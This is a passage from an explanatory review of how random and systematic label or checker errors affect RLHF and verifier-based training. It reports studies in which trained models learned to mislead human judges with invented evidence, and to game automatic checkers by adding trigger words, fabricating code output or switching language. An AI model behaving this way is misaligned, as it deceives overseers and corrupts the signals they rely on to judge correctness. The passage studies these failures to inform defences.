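Researchers designed a study to explain why a model can improve when it is rewarded for giving its own most common answer. For one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, that answer was right on only about a third of the problems at the start of training. But its mistakes were specific to each problem, so they cancelled out, and the update pointed in the same direction as with correct rewards. The model still improved less than it did with correct rewards. Its most common answer among 64 attempts was right on 74.7 percent of a set of test problems before training and 77.2 percent after 20 steps, compared with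 84.5 percent after training with correct rewards.

The result therefore applies only to the direction of single steps. Wilson and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of flipped reward, so the table does not show where training would have ended. All the problems were mathematical, and a program supplied the labels. Wilson and colleagues expect labels to fail where errors recur across problems, as with widely held misconceptions, but they did not test this on human labels.

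The algebra does carry over to a reward model, at least at the start of training. Let y be 1 if the annotator chose output A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the reward model's probability that she would choose A. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair pushes the score gap in proportion to p − y. With random flips the average becomes

(1 − 2e)(p − y) + e(2p − 1).

Before training, the outputs have roughly equal scores, so p is about one half, the second term vanishes, and only the shrinkage remains. As the scores separate, the second term pulls them back together, which explains the smaller gaps described earlier.

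### Training a model to win approval

So far, the outputs have stayed fixed while annotators judged them. When a developer trains a model against a reward model, the outputs change, and those that annotators wrongly approve can become more common. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue, without data of their own, that this training can amplify a bias the reward model has learned.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, 45 percent are plainly wrong, and 5 percent are wrong but persuasive. Annotators approve 80 percent of the correct answers, 30 percent of the plainly wrong ones and 90 percent of the persuasive ones. The annotators' overall error rate is 28 percent, and less than a sixth of their errors are on persuasive answers. A reward model learns these approval rates exactly, and the developer uses it to score several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

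| Answers generated | Annotators would approve | Correct | Correct if the same 28% of errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 77% | 94% |
| 20 | 86% | 36% | above 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6% | above 99.9% |

Using the reward model to choose among four answers helps, because it mostly avoids obvious mistakes. Among 100 answers, at least one is almost certainly persuasive but wrong, and the reward model picks it. Annotator approval keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who relied on the same annotators would think the results were steadily improving.

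In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. People checking programs in a pilot study had written roughly two simple tests themselves.

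The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct decisions. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

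| Training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but on the question-answering task it raised the judges' average flip rate on wrong answers from below one half to above it. A larger panel would probably have rejected a typical wrong answer before training and approved one afterwards.

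Judges reported that the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained the model with the true answers as the reward, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often.

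The models were small even for 2024, and the training had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025) and found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The program also cut the passages so short that, for about 87 percent of questions, the model being trained lacked the information to answer. This left it little chance of learning to be correct, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

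Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference training with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but went back to the missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the other two kinds of training or the human evaluation.

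The original false-positive rates are still valid measurements of how those judges responded to those outputs. They show what can happen when the training signal contains almost no information about correctness, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where annotators can check at least some of what they read. Neither study measured how often people approve wrong answers from a model trained without these faults.

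### Errors in automatic checkers

Most recent comparisons of random and systematic errors replace annotators with an automatic checker so that the researcher can know the correct reward for every output. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such checkers, including software tests, AI judges and programs that compare answers. They conclude that the rate of errors matters less than their structure, especially whether the model can learn to trigger them.

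Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and introduced one kind of error at a time into a perfect checker. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, even if the result was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6 percent with the perfect checker, stalled at 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6 percent when it was "python".

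"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model can begin with "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic properly. To include "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured, before training, whether outputs containing a phrase were better or worse than average. Already common phrases led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear before they could do harm.

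The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number caused a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept errors in only one direction, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but final accuracy was lower because training pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. By contrast, a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that caused language-detection errors.

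With a perfect checker on every tenth step, models that would have plateaued still improved, only later, but preventing a collapse required the checker on every second step. A project with expert labels for a small share of its data might therefore correct a mild shared bias but not contain a severe one.

Models trained against AI judges have collapsed even when nobody deliberately changed the judges' verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve anything opening with a phrase typical of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94 percent of its outputs were "Thought Process:". In a less extreme case, a weak judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39 to 65 percent. The same growth did not occur with a strong judge.

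### Where the results disagree

Some researchers have found that systematic errors do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model to write programs, using a public set of tests that accepts some wrong programs every time they appear. Zhang trained a second copy on the same tasks with a much larger set of tests, and ran each version five times for 400 steps. The first model's average reward was about 8 points too high, and nearly half of its undeserved rewards went to programs with real bugs. Yet on new tasks it was 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the second model, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

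The errors in this experiment recurred on the same tasks, but the wrong programs seem to have had little in common. All 55 in the largest group that Zhang examined were different. Without a trick that worked across tasks, the model had little to learn from its undeserved rewards, and the share of these rewards did not grow during training. This fits Wilson and colleagues' account, in which errors specific to a problem cancel out. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang does not claim that the result would hold for larger models or longer training.

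Random errors can also do harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write programs while reversing the test results of every answer to some problems. Its average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with correct results when they reversed the results for up to 20 percent of problems, and within about 2 points at 30 percent, but dropped substantially at 40 percent. When they instead reversed 10 percent of results separately for each answer or each test, the best score fell from 0.90 to about 0.86. These were short runs with few repetitions, and the researchers say their controlled noise does not represent a checker's persistent blind spots.

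The theory of random errors in this kind of training uses sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the quantity from earlier sections. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the theory, a model should learn more slowly as this quantity approaches zero, learn nothing at zero, and get worse below it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes an experiment with independent flips on more than 10,000 programming problems. The results matched these predictions, except that wrongly accepted programs did more damage than wrongly rejected ones even when the quantity was the same.

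Other models have followed the theory less closely. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model scored 72 percent on a mathematics test with rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions, and 76 percent without reversals. A Llama model collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate. In another study they review, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the flip rate.

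Afsharrad and colleagues found that reward models tolerate imprecise grading, which doesn't contradict the results above because their experiment didn't test bias in one direction. They trained reward models on graded preferences and added what they call systematic shift noise. The name is misleading, because each shifted label moved one grade up or down with equal probability, so the shifts average out. The scale also includes a tie, so moving one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. When they shifted every label, average accuracy on a benchmark was 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the original labels. Replacing half the labels with random grades reversed about a fifth of the preferences and reduced accuracy to 75.7 percent.

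Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made a fairer comparison using simulated robots in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. A program supplied the preference labels, and the researchers flipped between 10 and 40 percent of them, either uniformly or according to features of the movements. They trained with RIME, a method that tries to detect and remove wrong labels. In some of the feature-dependent settings, RIME did much worse than with uniform flips, and methods with no such filter beat it in most settings. But on a simulated walker, RIME handled flips that depended on the forces in the joints better than uniform ones, so a pattern in the errors can help a filter find them as well as help a model learn them.

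### What a random-flip test can show

Papers that propose a new training method often include a robustness test with randomly flipped labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping the preferred and rejected responses in randomly chosen pairs to represent human annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flips 10 or 30 percent of the labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, and calls this a test of robustness to annotator noise.

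A test that flips labels at random measures how much worse a method performs when annotators hit the wrong key or guess. This is useful because real labels contain such errors, and methods differ in how many they can tolerate with limited data. But the test doesn't measure tolerance of subjective or contradictory labels in general, because groups of annotators with different standards disagree in systematic ways.

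A method can pass the test while reproducing a shared bias in full. Return to the crowd with flip rates of 20 percent on most items and 70 percent on the misleading tenth, and suppose that a model can recognise the misleading items and has plenty of data. It learns the wrong answer to all of them, so it is right on 90 percent of items. If a researcher now flips another 20 percent of the labels at random, the two rates become

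0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Both stay on the same side of one half, so the model makes the same decisions as before. The test correctly shows no loss of accuracy, but the model was already wrong on a tenth of the items before the test.

Checking the model against more labels from the same crowd would hide the problem, because the biased model would score higher than a perfectly accurate one and the researcher would choose it. The biased model agrees with 80 percent of the labels on ordinary items and 70 percent on misleading ones, or 79 percent overall. A perfectly accurate model would agree with only 75 percent overall, because it would disagree with most annotators on the misleading items.

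The choice of model can also inflate the results of a flip test. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards improved one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model may have already seen the benchmark. If a model improves that much with random rewards, its ability to withstand 30 percent flips is weak evidence that the training method tolerates noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. They recommend including random rewards as a baseline and testing more than one family of models.

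A more informative test would flip the same share of labels in two ways, once at random and once by a rule based on something known to sway annotators, such as a confident tone. The difference between the two results would show how much the method depends on errors being independent. The rule would have to make most labels wrong on some kinds of item, and the answers used for scoring would have to come from outside the crowd.
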